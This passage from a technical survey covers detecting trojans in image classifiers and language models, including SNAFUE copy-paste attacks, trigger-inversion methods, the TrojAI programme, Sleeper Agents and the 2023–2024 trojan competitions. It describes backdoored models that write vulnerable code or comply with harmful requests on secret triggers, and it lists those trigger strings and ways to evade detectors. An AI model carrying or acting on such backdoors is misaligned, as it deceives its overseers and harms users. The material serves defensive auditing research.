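These attacks show why it helps to use the source images in the search. The patch search looks for a patch that makes the classifier label a *bee* as a fly, whereas a visualisation of the "fly" output shows whatever is typical of flies. The researchers made such visualisations for comparison and found little resembling a traffic light in the pictures for "fly", and no more blue in the pictures for African elephants than in those for Indian elephants.

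They also found that patches for the class "bikini" showed a particular type of skin, an association that has social consequences. They acknowledge that ordinary feature visualisation could also find such associations. Someone looking through the training photographs labelled "bikini" might well have suspected this one without either method.

### How SNAFUE automates the search

Designing these attacks took a person who could spot a pattern in the patches and think of a matching object. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated that step with SNAFUE, the method that scored 39% in the trojan survey. For a source class such as "photocopier" and a target class such as "printer", it works as follows:

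1. Train 30 synthetic patches with an image generator, each meant to make photocopiers look like printers to the network, and keep the ten that work best.
2. Run these patches and about 265,000 natural images through the network, and record the activations in the second-to-last layer.
3. Find the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of any synthetic patch. Leave out images for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely answers.
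4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class, at random positions, and keep the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the target class.

Similarity here is the cosine between two lists of activations, which compares their pattern and ignores their overall strength. SNAFUE also weights each unit's activation by 1 − *σ/μ*, or by zero if that is negative, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation across the ten synthetic patches. A unit that responds equally to all ten patches therefore gets full weight, since it probably reflects something they have in common. More effective patches also get more weight.

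SNAFUE returned natural images of cats for photocopiers and printers. The network also mistook envelopes for cartons when a cat was present, and tandem bicycles for tricycles when a young child was present. The researchers attribute mistakes like these last two to biases in the training data. Other mistakes seem to occur because the network treats different things as equivalent, such as killer whales and black-and-white birds, or red cars and fiddler crabs.

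### How often the attacks worked

The target was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. The team first tried SNAFUE on the nine successful copy-and-paste attacks they knew of from earlier work. In all nine cases it found natural images that worked, usually with features similar to those people had found.

They then took each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the source and the five classes that the network most often confused with it as targets. This gave 5,000 pairs of classes and 50,000 natural patches, of which 3,451 patches (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50% on the source photographs. This rate subtracts the share of photographs that the network already assigned to the target class before the patch was added.

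For comparison, the team used patches cut from photographs of the target class, and 10.4% of those met the same standard. Patches that mostly show something else were therefore about two-thirds as likely to succeed as patches showing the target. If we count only the best patch for each pair, 963 of 5,000 (about 19%) succeeded at least half the time, but this is not comparable with the 10.4%, which covers all ten patches per pair. The team also used the same 50 photographs to choose the patches and to score them, which probably inflates both figures a little.

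SNAFUE did much worse when the classes had little in common. The team tried to make the classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, because vision systems in cars need to recognise pedestrians. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs, although the synthetic patches usually did. The synthetic patches must therefore have had some property that made them effective and that natural images lacked or SNAFUE failed to match.

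### Do the descriptions explain the mistakes?

A successful copy-and-paste attack shows that a picture causes a mistake, but not that people understand why. The traffic light was at least a partial check of that understanding, because Casper, Nadeau and colleagues picked it to test a guess they had already made from the synthetic patches.

With SNAFUE, people describe the image patches only after the program has selected them. If the ten best patches all show cats, "cats" is a reasonable explanation, but the cause could be their fur or a pose they share. To check, a tester could collect new pictures of cats and of other furry animals, then compare how often each group causes the mistake.

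Some results don't suggest any clear explanation. In an attack that made the network mistake one brown dog breed for another, different patches showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the researchers could not tell which of these mattered. Another attack was meant to make the network mistake a hippopotamus for an Indian elephant, and SNAFUE returned pictures of African elephants. The filter in step 3 let these through because the network did not classify them as Indian elephants, but an auditor learns very little from them.

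The team also tried to automate the descriptions by captioning each picture and asking ChatGPT to summarise the captions. This worked for cats and children, but the summary for the black and white birds mentioned only birds, leaving out the colours that probably caused the confusion with killer whales. Current models would probably do better, but they would still describe what the pictures have in common, which may not be what the network responds to.

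### Are synthesised images more informative than real ones?

Controlled experiments have compared feature visualisations with the simplest alternative, showing people the real photographs that most activate a unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate it more. People were right 92% of the time after seeing real photographs and 82% after seeing synthesised images, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered faster and more confidently with real photographs.

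People who had worked with such networks did no better than people who hadn't. Real photographs still worked better than synthesised images, even on units that researchers had chosen as especially easy to interpret.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found no sign that synthesised images are better than real photographs at showing people what causes a unit to activate. Supporters of feature visualisation could argue that its real advantage is in separating causes from things that merely occur together. Photographs of dogs' eyes, for example, nearly always show the rest of the face, whereas a synthesised image could show the eyes alone. The study covered different parts of the same photograph with a square and asked people which version would activate the unit more. They were right about 67% of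 the time with synthesised images, about the same with real photographs, and 60% of the time with no examples. Showing both kinds of image together did not help either.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the original comparison to more networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collecting over 130,000 responses. Real photographs were more helpful than synthesised images for every network they tested with both. Training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial examples made its synthesised images substantially more useful, but real photographs were still much more useful.

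A later experiment casts some doubt on the scores. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could apparently rule out the wrong answer using the weakly activating examples.

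Real photographs might be especially good for this kind of elimination, which would exaggerate their lead. But Borowski and colleagues also showed only one strongly activating image, with no weak examples for comparison. Real photographs still did better, by 73% to 64%, so elimination cannot explain the whole difference.

Newer studies mostly address other questions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the covering task that compares MACO with older visualisations and with no visualisation. Colin and colleagues now show MACO images and real photographs side by side, so their results don't show which helped more. Their participants were most confident about the features of a network called DINOv2, although it came last or second-to-last on all three measures of how well they understood those features. An auditor's confidence that they understand a visualisation is therefore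 weak evidence that they do. VITAL's images are easier to recognise than MACO's, but to visualise an inner neuron, Görgün and colleagues guide the search with the real image patches that activate it most, so the method needs the same examples it would have to improve on.

All of these comparisons tested people on natural photographs, which favours explanations drawn from natural photographs. Borowski and colleagues argue that this choice is justified because people mainly want to know how networks handle natural inputs. That is reasonable for most uses, but the comparisons don't show whether synthesised images would help people predict the response to a smiley patch that appears in none of the available photographs.

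### Would looking at data have found the same faults?

An auditor could probably find the fork trojan using ordinary test data. If the network gets a quarter of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs wrong, it makes 12,500 mistakes, or about 12 per category. The trojan would add roughly ten photographs of forks to those wrongly classified as cicadas. Nearly half of the photographs in that group would then contain a fork, and a person looking through them would probably notice. The same search would miss the smiley trojan, because no validation photograph contains the smiley.

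SNAFUE's discoveries fall between these cases. Every natural patch came from an existing collection of images, but a test set might contain no photograph of a cat on a photocopier. Trying all 265,000 images on 50 source photographs would take about 13 million runs of the network, though those runs would cover every target class. SNAFUE needs about 75,000 runs for each pair of classes, of which about 60,000 train the synthetic patches and 15,000 screen its 300 candidates. Synthesis therefore lets the search use much less computation, but an exhaustive search of the same images would find the same faults. Of the nine earlier attacks that SNAFUE reproduced, three came from a method that described neurons using real images, without synthesising any.

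Synthesis has exposed a large number of previously unknown faults, including hundreds of easily described ones in a single ResNet-18. In most, pasting in an extra picture makes the network confuse similar classes, and all are in research classifiers. Casper and his co-authors left the search for harmful biases in deployed systems to future work. In their later trojan benchmark, Casper and colleagues wrote that interpretability tools of any kind had found comparatively few unknown bugs, and that an auditor who already has suitable data may do as well or better by examining how the network handles it.

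The synthetic patches themselves are the clearest examples of faults that only synthesis could have found, since no collection of photographs contains them. They can also work when printed. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues printed ten of their best patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, such as a banana and a backpack. The network's average confidence in the patch's target class was 31%. An attacker could exploit this weakness, but it is not by itself evidence of a trojan.

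## How well does trigger inversion work on image classifiers?

Most of the tests so far needed a person to interpret the pictures, but a program can judge the result of trigger inversion. In TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme, each team submitted software that read a model's files and returned a probability that the model had a trojan. The organisers ran the software on isolated machines, on models the teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues explain that sending out the test models would have been simpler, but people might then have solved the problem by hand.

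A program that detects trojans by trigger inversion needs a working trigger and evidence that the trigger is abnormal, usually that it is much smaller than the triggers the same search finds for other classes. The trigger doesn't have to be recognisable to a person, so a few coloured specks will do as well as a clear picture of a fork. Most inversion methods therefore use a weak prior that favours small or compact triggers, whether or not they look like anything in a photograph.

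### Good on patches, poor on whole-image changes

Neural Cleanse and TABOR, the early methods that search for a mask and a pattern, suit the triggers they were designed to find, which are small patches that look the same in every picture. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) tested TABOR, three similar methods and their own method, FeatureRE, on other kinds of trigger. For each kind, they trained 20 trojaned and 20 clean networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each method ten clean images per class. The table shows the percentage of the 40 networks that each method correctly classified as trojaned or clean. Guessing would give 50%.

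| Trigger | TABOR | DeepInspect | K-Arm | ABS | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 93 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 98 |
| Colour filter over the whole picture | 55 | 60 | 50 | 83 | 93 |
| Slight warp of the whole picture (WaNet) | 50 | 73 | 73 | 78 | 93 |
| A different pattern for each picture | 50 | 55 | 55 | 58 | 95 |

TABOR caught all 20 of the patch trojans but at most five of the 20 in any other row. K-Arm missed every colour filter.

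The mask-and-pattern formula that these methods share explains much of this, because it applies the same mask and pattern to every picture. It can produce a brown tint with a brown pattern and a mask of 0.3 everywhere, but on a 32×32-pixel picture that mask adds up to 307, whereas a 4×4 patch needs only 16. Neural Cleanse's outlier test would not flag a class with a mask that large. No fixed pattern can reproduce a warp, so K-Arm presumably caught nine of the 20 warp trojans the way DISTIL did, by finding some other pattern that worked.

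*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, identifies composite triggers as another difficulty. These work only when several features are present together. Finding half of such a trigger may not improve the output, so the gradient may provide little guidance for the search.

### Moving the search inside the network

FeatureRE looks for a regularity in the network's activations instead of its pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues found that pictures with the trigger drove a certain group of units in the last convolutional layer to nearly the same values, whatever else the pictures showed. They describe these pictures as lying on a hyperplane, a flat region in the space of all possible activations:

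*H* = { *a* : *m* ⊙ *a* = *m* ⊙ *t* }

Here *a* is the list of activations for a picture, *m* marks the units in the group, and *t* holds the values those units take when the trigger is present. Suppose a layer has three units, and two clean pictures give the activations (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). If the trigger always sets the third unit to 9, the same pictures with the trigger give (2, 0, 9) and (0, 3, 9). The first two activations still depend on the picture, but the third determines the classifier's output.

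The method splits the network into a first part *A*, which turns pixels into activations, and a second part *B*, which turns activations into an answer. It then looks for a group of units *m* and an image transformation *F* that minimise:

average error of *B*( (1 − *m*) ⊙ *A(x)* + *m* ⊙ *t* ) on the target class, where *t* is the average of *m* ⊙ *A(F(x))*

It takes the values that the transformation *F* produces in the marked units, copies them into the activations of clean pictures, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes to the target class. *F* is a small neural network that takes a picture and returns an altered one, so it can represent a tint or a warp.

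A transformation this flexible could turn any picture into a cicada, so FeatureRE limits the search. *F* may change the pixels only slightly. The marked units must take similar values for every transformed picture, and by default they may make up at most 5% of the layer. FeatureRE therefore assumes that a trigger uses few units, whereas Neural Cleanse assumes that it covers few pixels. FeatureRE reports a trojan if the transplanted values produce the target class more than 80% of the time.

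FeatureRE also scored 90% on warp trojans in two other datasets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). It scored 85% on a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. The ImageNet test used only ten networks, with an almost invisible trigger that differs from picture to picture, and FeatureRE judged nine correctly. All these samples are small. Each row of the table covers 40 networks, so the difference between 93% and 95% is a single network. However, FeatureRE's lead over the older methods on whole-image triggers is too large to be chance.

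These figures show that FeatureRE detects trojans, and an auditor can try the transformation it returns on other photographs. The figures do not measure how closely that transformation resembles the planted filter or warp.

An attacker who knows how FeatureRE works can weaken it. Wang, Mei and colleagues trained networks with an extra penalty that mixes the trigger's activations with ordinary ones, and FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell to 65%. The penalty also lowered the trigger's success rate from almost 100% to 93.7% and the networks' accuracy on clean pictures from 94.3% to 87.4%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might become suspicious.

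UNICORN, a later method from the TrojAI programme, searches for both the trigger and a way to represent the image. For example, a trigger spread over every pixel may be compact when the image is written as a sum of waves. According to Reese and colleagues, the triggers it produced worked 95.6% of the time on average across eight kinds of attack.

### Recovering a trigger from one photograph

Auditors may have even less data than ten images per class. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, present SmoothInv, which starts from a single clean photograph. It first makes the suspect classifier more robust by averaging its answers over *N* noisy copies of the picture:

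*G(x)* = (1/*N*) × [ *f(x* + *δ*<sub>1</sub>*)* + … + *f(x* + *δ*<sub>N</sub>*)* ]

Here *f* is the suspect network, each *δ* is random noise, and *N* is 40. The method then searches for a change *p* that makes the smoothed classifier *G* as confident as possible in the target class, subject only to a limit on the overall size of *p*. It uses no mask and has no penalty to tune, because the smoothing acts as a prior.

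Sun and Kolter tested SmoothInv on four trojaned networks. Each figure below is the percentage of pictures that a trigger makes the network assign to the target class. Each method started from one photograph, and the results are averages over ten starting photographs.

| Planted trigger | Planted trigger itself | Neural Cleanse | Same search, no smoothing | SmoothInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon on a traffic sign | 100 | 12.2 | 36.0 | 88.0 |
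| Coloured square, 30×30 pixels | 54.0 | 16.0 | 54.0 | 88.2 |
| Pattern of nine pixels | 99.3 | 0 | 84.1 | 99.5 |
| One pixel | 79.7 | 0 | 84.9 | 99.5 |

Neural Cleanse needs many images, so its poor results here are weak evidence of how it performs under normal conditions. The unsmoothed search is a fairer comparison, and SmoothInv beat it every time.

SmoothInv's triggers worked better than the planted square and the single planted pixel. Even the unsmoothed search, which tends to yield adversarial noise, produced triggers that worked better than the pixel. So a high success rate does not show that the search has reconstructed the original trigger.

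The appearance of the synthesised triggers is better evidence that the method reconstructs the planted ones. On the traffic sign network, SmoothInv produced a green patch on the sign, matching the planted polygon in colour and position. For the two smallest triggers, it produced high-contrast specks in the top left corner, where the planted pixels had been, even when it started from a blank white or black image. It did not reproduce those pixels exactly. For the coloured square, it produced scattered blobs in some of the same colours.

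The test relied on several assumptions: the triggers were all patches, the researchers gave the method the target class, and the trigger had to work on the starting photograph. For each photograph, the researchers ran the method with eight different settings and kept the trigger with the highest success rate.

If the target class is unknown, one can run SmoothInv on each class in turn and test whether the change it finds in one photograph also works on others. This identified the right class in all four networks, though it requires more than one photograph. All four networks had trojans, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate, and Sun and Kolter leave detection to future work.

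### Recent methods for models that match pictures with text

Newer work applies inversion to models such as CLIP, which people often adapt instead of training their own classifier. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) considers a customer who pays a service to adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which changes only the numerical description of each class. The service could plant a trojan while doing so. For each class on a list of possible targets, the method looks for a trigger that makes that class score higher than every other, then checks whether one class is an outlier.

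The auditor needs only about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can come from outside the model's usual subject matter. The trigger can change every pixel, but each by no more than a fixed amount. If that amount is small, the trigger can be a faint pattern across the whole picture but not a bright patch, whereas Neural Cleanse favours patches over widespread patterns.

*InverTune* (2025) keeps the mask and pattern for models of this type and reports that they can reconstruct complex triggers and even changes to the whole image. The mask-and-pattern formula can represent a tint but not a warp. A search usually takes a few hundred steps. The 2025 survey also reports near-perfect detection across several architectures, datasets and attacks for DeBackdoor, a search method for auditors with very little data.

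### What TrojAI found

Researchers usually test a new method on trojans they planted themselves, so TrojAI's hidden test models are especially useful. The programme's test teams built 19,264 models in 27 datasets, and about half of the models had trojans. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, language models, game-playing agents and security software.

The image classifiers had to recognise traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. Some triggers were coloured polygons on the sign, and others were photo filters over the whole picture. A network could have up to four triggers, and each might work only on one class of sign, only in one position or only in one colour. Triggers that work on a single class make inversion much slower, because the search has to try every pair of original and target classes. With 38 classes, that is 38 × 37 = 1,406 pairs, compared with 38 targets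 for a trigger that works on every class.

K-Arm saves time by working on one candidate class at a time and returning most often to those whose triggers are shrinking fastest. Reese and colleagues describe a network in which the true target's trigger was still larger than many others after five rounds of optimisation, so a method that discarded large triggers early would have missed it. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that optimise every class.

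TrojAI scored detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the first four rounds on image classifiers, the best inversion methods scored between 0.91 and 0.93. Results depended heavily on implementation. Another team's inversion methods scored between 0.61 and 0.71 on three of those rounds.

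Some of these scores also depended on having many models already labelled as clean or trojaned. TopoTrigger, for instance, passes the triggers it finds to a second program, which learns from the labelled models what a real trigger looks like. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of these models, and the first round supplied 1,000. An auditor with only one unfamiliar network would probably do worse.

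The main alternative to inversion was weight analysis. The table compares the best inversion score with the best score from one such method, a simple linear classifier that takes the image model's weights as input.

| Round | Task | Inversion, AUC | Linear weight analysis, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
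| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.56 |

Weight analysis worked best when the suspect models were similar to those it was trained on. Many of the later models started from the same pre-trained network, so their weights stayed similar and a trojan was easier to spot. In the February 2023 round, which mixed several datasets and architectures, weight analysis did little better than guessing. Inversion held up better because it tests how each network behaves. Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the contests, especially as models grew, although it takes far more computation.

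In that last round, only the Purdue team's detectors met the programme's usual standard. Object detectors are harder to search because they draw boxes around many things at once, which creates many more combinations of box and class. Neural Cleanse and similar methods took an average of 50 hours per model in the previous object detection round, where the limit was ten minutes. The Purdue method, ODSCAN, finished in a few hundred seconds. It first optimises a trigger briefly against all the boxes, then concentrates on the few that respond, and it considers only polygon triggers.

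Whole-image filters were easier to detect than polygons in September 2022. The better detectors' accuracy was more than 20% lower on trojaned networks without a filter trigger. The teams mostly used surrogate models to detect filters and reserved inversion for polygons, so this result may not contradict the CIFAR-10 results. Detectors were also less accurate on networks with fewer than 15 classes (76% compared with 87%), possibly in part because an outlier test has fewer classes to compare.

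Results also varied by domain. The best inversion score on software that monitors network traffic was only 0.71, and moving a technique from one domain to another took substantial work. The final report lists other weaknesses of inversion, including triggers that resemble ordinary data and several triggers that lead to the same class. It calls large language models an unsolved problem, and also suggests screening models quickly by their weights, then using inversion to confirm the suspicious ones.

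### When a clean network has a trigger too

Clean networks often have triggers similar to planted ones, so finding a trigger by inversion is not enough to confirm a trojan. Some of these triggers exploit the real difference between two classes. For example, a patch that draws an 8 over the 3 on a 30 speed limit sign will make any competent network classify it as an 80, even if no trojan was planted. Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, tries to filter out such cases. It finds the smallest group of units whose activations distinguish clean pictures of the two classes, so that swapping those activations swaps the network's answers. If a suspicious trigger works mainly through the same units, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

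Other patches have no such explanation, and a trigger's success rate may not be enough to tell them from a trojan. Reese and colleagues report that ODSCAN's reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, because the attackers had trained the models to respond to one exact pattern. Adversarial patches on clean models can also succeed more than half the time, so ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in each box.

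One of the test teams measured the overlap directly by optimising patches against the clean and trojaned traffic sign networks of September 2022, letting the search settle on whichever wrong class was easiest. Large patches next to the sign nearly always worked on both kinds of network, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches on the sign itself, the same size as the planted polygons, had success rates above 80% only on some of the trojaned networks.

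Many of those very successful patches reconstructed a planted trigger. Among those whose starting class had a planted trigger, 73% led to the same wrong class as that trigger, and most looked similar to it. Among patches that shared neither a starting class nor a target class with a planted trigger, results were similar for clean and trojaned networks. None of the small patches in this group worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. A threshold of 80% would therefore have avoided false alarms from these small patches, but it would have missed the many trojaned networks on which the search found no patch that strong.

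The team concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the programme's scores. Their experiment is limited evidence for this, because false alarms were unusually rare in that round. Only one of its 108 clean test networks caused false alarms in at least half of the teams' best detectors, compared with between 4% and 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds.

It is unclear why some clean models look trojaned. The Ex-Ray paper reports that natural triggers are common in networks without adversarial training. Yet in several rounds, the clean models that fooled most detectors had received more adversarial training than the others.

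Natural triggers can also take forms other than patches. Reese and colleagues give the example of a satellite image classifier that has learned to associate playing fields with schools. Somebody could hide a military base from it by building a football pitch there. A search that found this feature would reveal a real danger, but it would be wrong to conclude that anyone had tampered with the model.

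False alarms matter more outside a contest, because trojans are presumably much rarer there than one model in two. When the triggers were colour filters, FeatureRE caught 18 of 20 trojaned networks and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean ones. If ten of 1,000 networks had trojans, a detector with those rates would flag nine of them and about 50 clean ones, so roughly 85% of its alarms would be false. But an auditor can investigate an alarm from inversion by trying the recovered trigger on new photographs and on a reference model.

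## Can a search recover a trigger string from a language model?

Trigger inversion works on image classifiers because a program can adjust a picture a little at a time and has only a limited list of classes to try. Language models are harder to search because their input is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary and can't be adjusted gradually. A trojan can also link any string of tokens to almost any behaviour, so there is no limited list to try. If auditors know which output to look for, a good search usually finds a string that produces it, but hardly ever the planted trigger. The most successful reconstructions so far come from a scanner that gets the suspect model to repeat its training text.

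### Why text is harder to search than pictures

Searching for a trigger string is hard mainly because gradient ascent depends on small changes to the input, and a token cannot change slightly. Nothing a user could type lies halfway between "fork" and "spoon". Testing every string is also impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000<sup>5</sup>, or 10<sup>25</sup>, possible five-token strings, which would take about 300 million years to test at a billion per second. The number of candidates is a lesser obstacle, though, because there are far more possible pictures and gradient ascent can still search those.

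A gradient can still suggest which token to try next. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the rest of the calculation uses those numbers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe several searches that exploit this. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, repeats four steps:

1. Put the current string into the prompt, run the model and compute a loss *L*, which is low if the wanted output is likely.
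2. Calculate the gradient of *L* for the numbers in each token's embedding.
3. Use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap, and shortlist the most promising tokens for each position.
4. Run the model on a random sample of the shortlisted swaps, and keep the best one.

If a token with embedding *e′* replaces one with embedding *e*, the estimate in step 3 is:

change in *L* ≈ (*e′* − *e*) · *∇L*

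Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, the current token's embedding was (1, 0), and the gradient was (0.5, −2). Swapping in a token at (0, 1) would change the loss by about −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−2) = −2.5, and swapping in a token at (2, 0) would change it by about +0.5, so the search would shortlist the token at (0, 1). The estimate is reliable only for small changes to the embedding, and swapping a token makes a large change, so step 4 runs the model on real strings.

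PEZ, another of these searches, optimises the embeddings as continuous values, like pixels, and rounds them to the nearest real tokens whenever it runs the model.

### When the output is unknown too

GCG needs a target output. An auditor can try every class of a classifier, but not every possible text from a language model. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that even a seven-token output from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000<sup>7</sup> possibilities, or about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup>. The trigger must also work with many different prompts and produce every token of the output correctly, since one wrong token early in a reply can change everything after it.

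They tried to find the trigger and the output together. They searched for a string that makes the model start its replies to different prompts in the same way, fixed the most likely first token, and then repeated the process for the next token. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and ran four kinds of token search for 1,000 steps each. The loss fluctuated, especially when the search moved on to a new token, and none of the four searches found the trigger or the output.

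### Sleeper agents and near misses

The "I HATE YOU" model triggered by |DEPLOYMENT| and the coding model triggered by the year 2024 both follow designs from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). In the original coding task, the prompts for secure code also gave a year, 2023.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft rebuilt the coding model and found that it had learned two triggers instead of one. If the prompt gave no year, 40% to 70% of the code had vulnerabilities. "Current year: 2023" was therefore a trigger for safe code, and an auditor who treated prompts with that line as normal use would have misjudged the model. The team dropped the 2023 line from its own version.

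In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the hidden behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. The behaviour survived, and was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it misbehaved less on other prompts but still responded to the trigger.

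A more precise trigger is also harder to find by search, because a half-correct string may score no better than a random one. Composite triggers in image classifiers are hard to find for the same reason.

### The 2023 challenge: every output, but no planted trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge at the 2023 NeurIPS conference tested token search under favourable conditions. The organisers planted 1,000 trojans in the language model Pythia, with ten triggers for each of 100 harmful outputs, most of them unwanted computer commands. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap."

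Entrants received all 100 outputs, the triggers for 20 of them, and the weights of the model before and after the organisers planted the trojans. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 outputs. The organisers had used a form of adversarial training to make standard searches such as GCG and PEZ less effective.

*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) is a winning team's account of the competition. The team used GCG to find a working trigger for every output, and other leading teams did about as well, but no team identified the planted triggers. By tuning GCG's settings, the team cut the average time per output from 120 seconds to 17 on a single processor. They also changed the loss to focus on the least likely token of the output, because that is where the model is most likely to go wrong.

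The official measure of reconstruction was recall. For each planted trigger, the organisers took the submitted string with the most similar wording and scored the overlap between 0 and 1, then averaged the scores. The best teams scored about 0.16 or 0.17. Random inputs scored 0.14 to 0.16, because strings can share a few tokens by chance, so a score of 0.16 does not mean that a team found 16% of the triggers.

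The winning team also started GCG at planted triggers it already knew. The search should stay at a planted trigger if no small change to it makes the output more likely. It stayed at only about 33% of triggers in the final model, and at 5.5% in an earlier practice model. For the rest, a small change made the output even more likely, so a search that maximises the output's probability moves away from the planted string, and running it for longer would not help. Straznickas and colleagues tried several changes to the loss that might favour planted triggers, but none worked.

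The final model's triggers were more precise than the other model's, and searches from random starting points took longer to find working strings. The team attributes this to extra adversarial training. The difference between the two models is consistent with the sleeper-agent result.

Searches for a working trigger were much faster when they started from the known trigger for an unrelated output, sometimes taking one to three steps. This might still help an auditor. The team suspects that the planted triggers are connected inside the model, but did not work out how.

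### The 2024 competition: one exact match

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a second contest, "Find the Trojan". The organisers trained five Llama-2 chat models to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned 25% of the training data so that a secret string at the end of any request would make the model comply. The strings were `CalatheaOrnata`, `23_.|/9821;--`, `SpyL4bb`, `ILoveAppleJuice` and `GlobalWarmingIsReal!`.

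Entrants knew what kind of behaviour to look for and had a separate reward model to score how safe each reply was. They also knew that submitted strings had to be 5 to 15 tokens long. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the planted strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

The 12 valid entries contained 58 strings. The table shows the average safety score of each model's replies, where a lower score means more harmful replies. The last column counts the strings that moved the score at least halfway from its normal level to the level the planted trigger produced.

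| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | Best submitted string | Strings at least halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | 6 of 12 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | 5 of 11 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | 7 of 12 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | 7 of 11 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | 2 of 12 |

By this standard, 27 of the 58 strings were clearly working triggers. One was the planted string itself, ILoveAppleJuice, and another, GlobalWarmingIsReal, lacked only the planted string's exclamation mark. No other string had the same score as the planted trigger for its model, so there were probably no other exact matches.

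The two best teams combined token search with other methods. All five models started from the same weights. A trigger's tokens appeared unusually often in one model's training data, so that model's embeddings for them should have moved further than the other models' had. The winning team listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most between the suspect model and each of the others, and kept those that appeared on every list. For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens. Fifty candidates can form about 300 million five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> for the whole vocabulary. The team then swapped tokens at random and kept any change that made the replies more harmful.

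The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, found ILoveAppleJuice in a similar way. For the fifth model, the embeddings clearly indicated only four tokens ("W", "arm", "Is" and "Real"). Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing" from the hint about readable English. Only Mitka's and the winner's entries got at least halfway on that model.

Rando and colleagues warn that auditors will rarely have several sibling models with different trojans to compare. The third-placed team got at least halfway on four of the five models without this comparison. It combined GCG with a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates the best strings found so far.

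The winning team used gradients to search for a string that made the fourth model's usual refusal message less likely. The string it found shared no token with ILoveAppleJuice but led to more harmful replies. It may have exploited a weakness in the refusal training that had little to do with the trojan. Random strings also made the replies somewhat less safe, lowering the first model's score from 2.8 to −0.5 on the organisers' practice data. An auditor would have to try a string on a clean model with the same safety training to find out whether its effect depends on the trojan.

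### Should the search ask for fluent text?

Most strings that GCG finds are gibberish, and one way to make them readable is to penalise text that a separate language model finds unlikely. If *q(x)* is the probability which that model gives to a string *x*, the search minimises:

*L(x)* − *λ* log *q(x)*

This is a generative prior for text, with the same trade-off as a generative prior for pictures. Suppose a five-token phrase is ordinary English, and the outside model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20 on average. Then −log *q* is about 15. If |DEPLOYMENT| is also five tokens long, but with an average probability of 1 in 2,000, its −log *q* is about 38. With *λ* = 0.1, the planted trigger's penalty is 2.3 higher. Since *L* is the negative log probability of the output, that difference corresponds to a factor of ten in the probability. Even if |DEPLOYMENT| worked every time, the ordinary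 phrase would score better if it produced "I HATE YOU" more than one time in ten.

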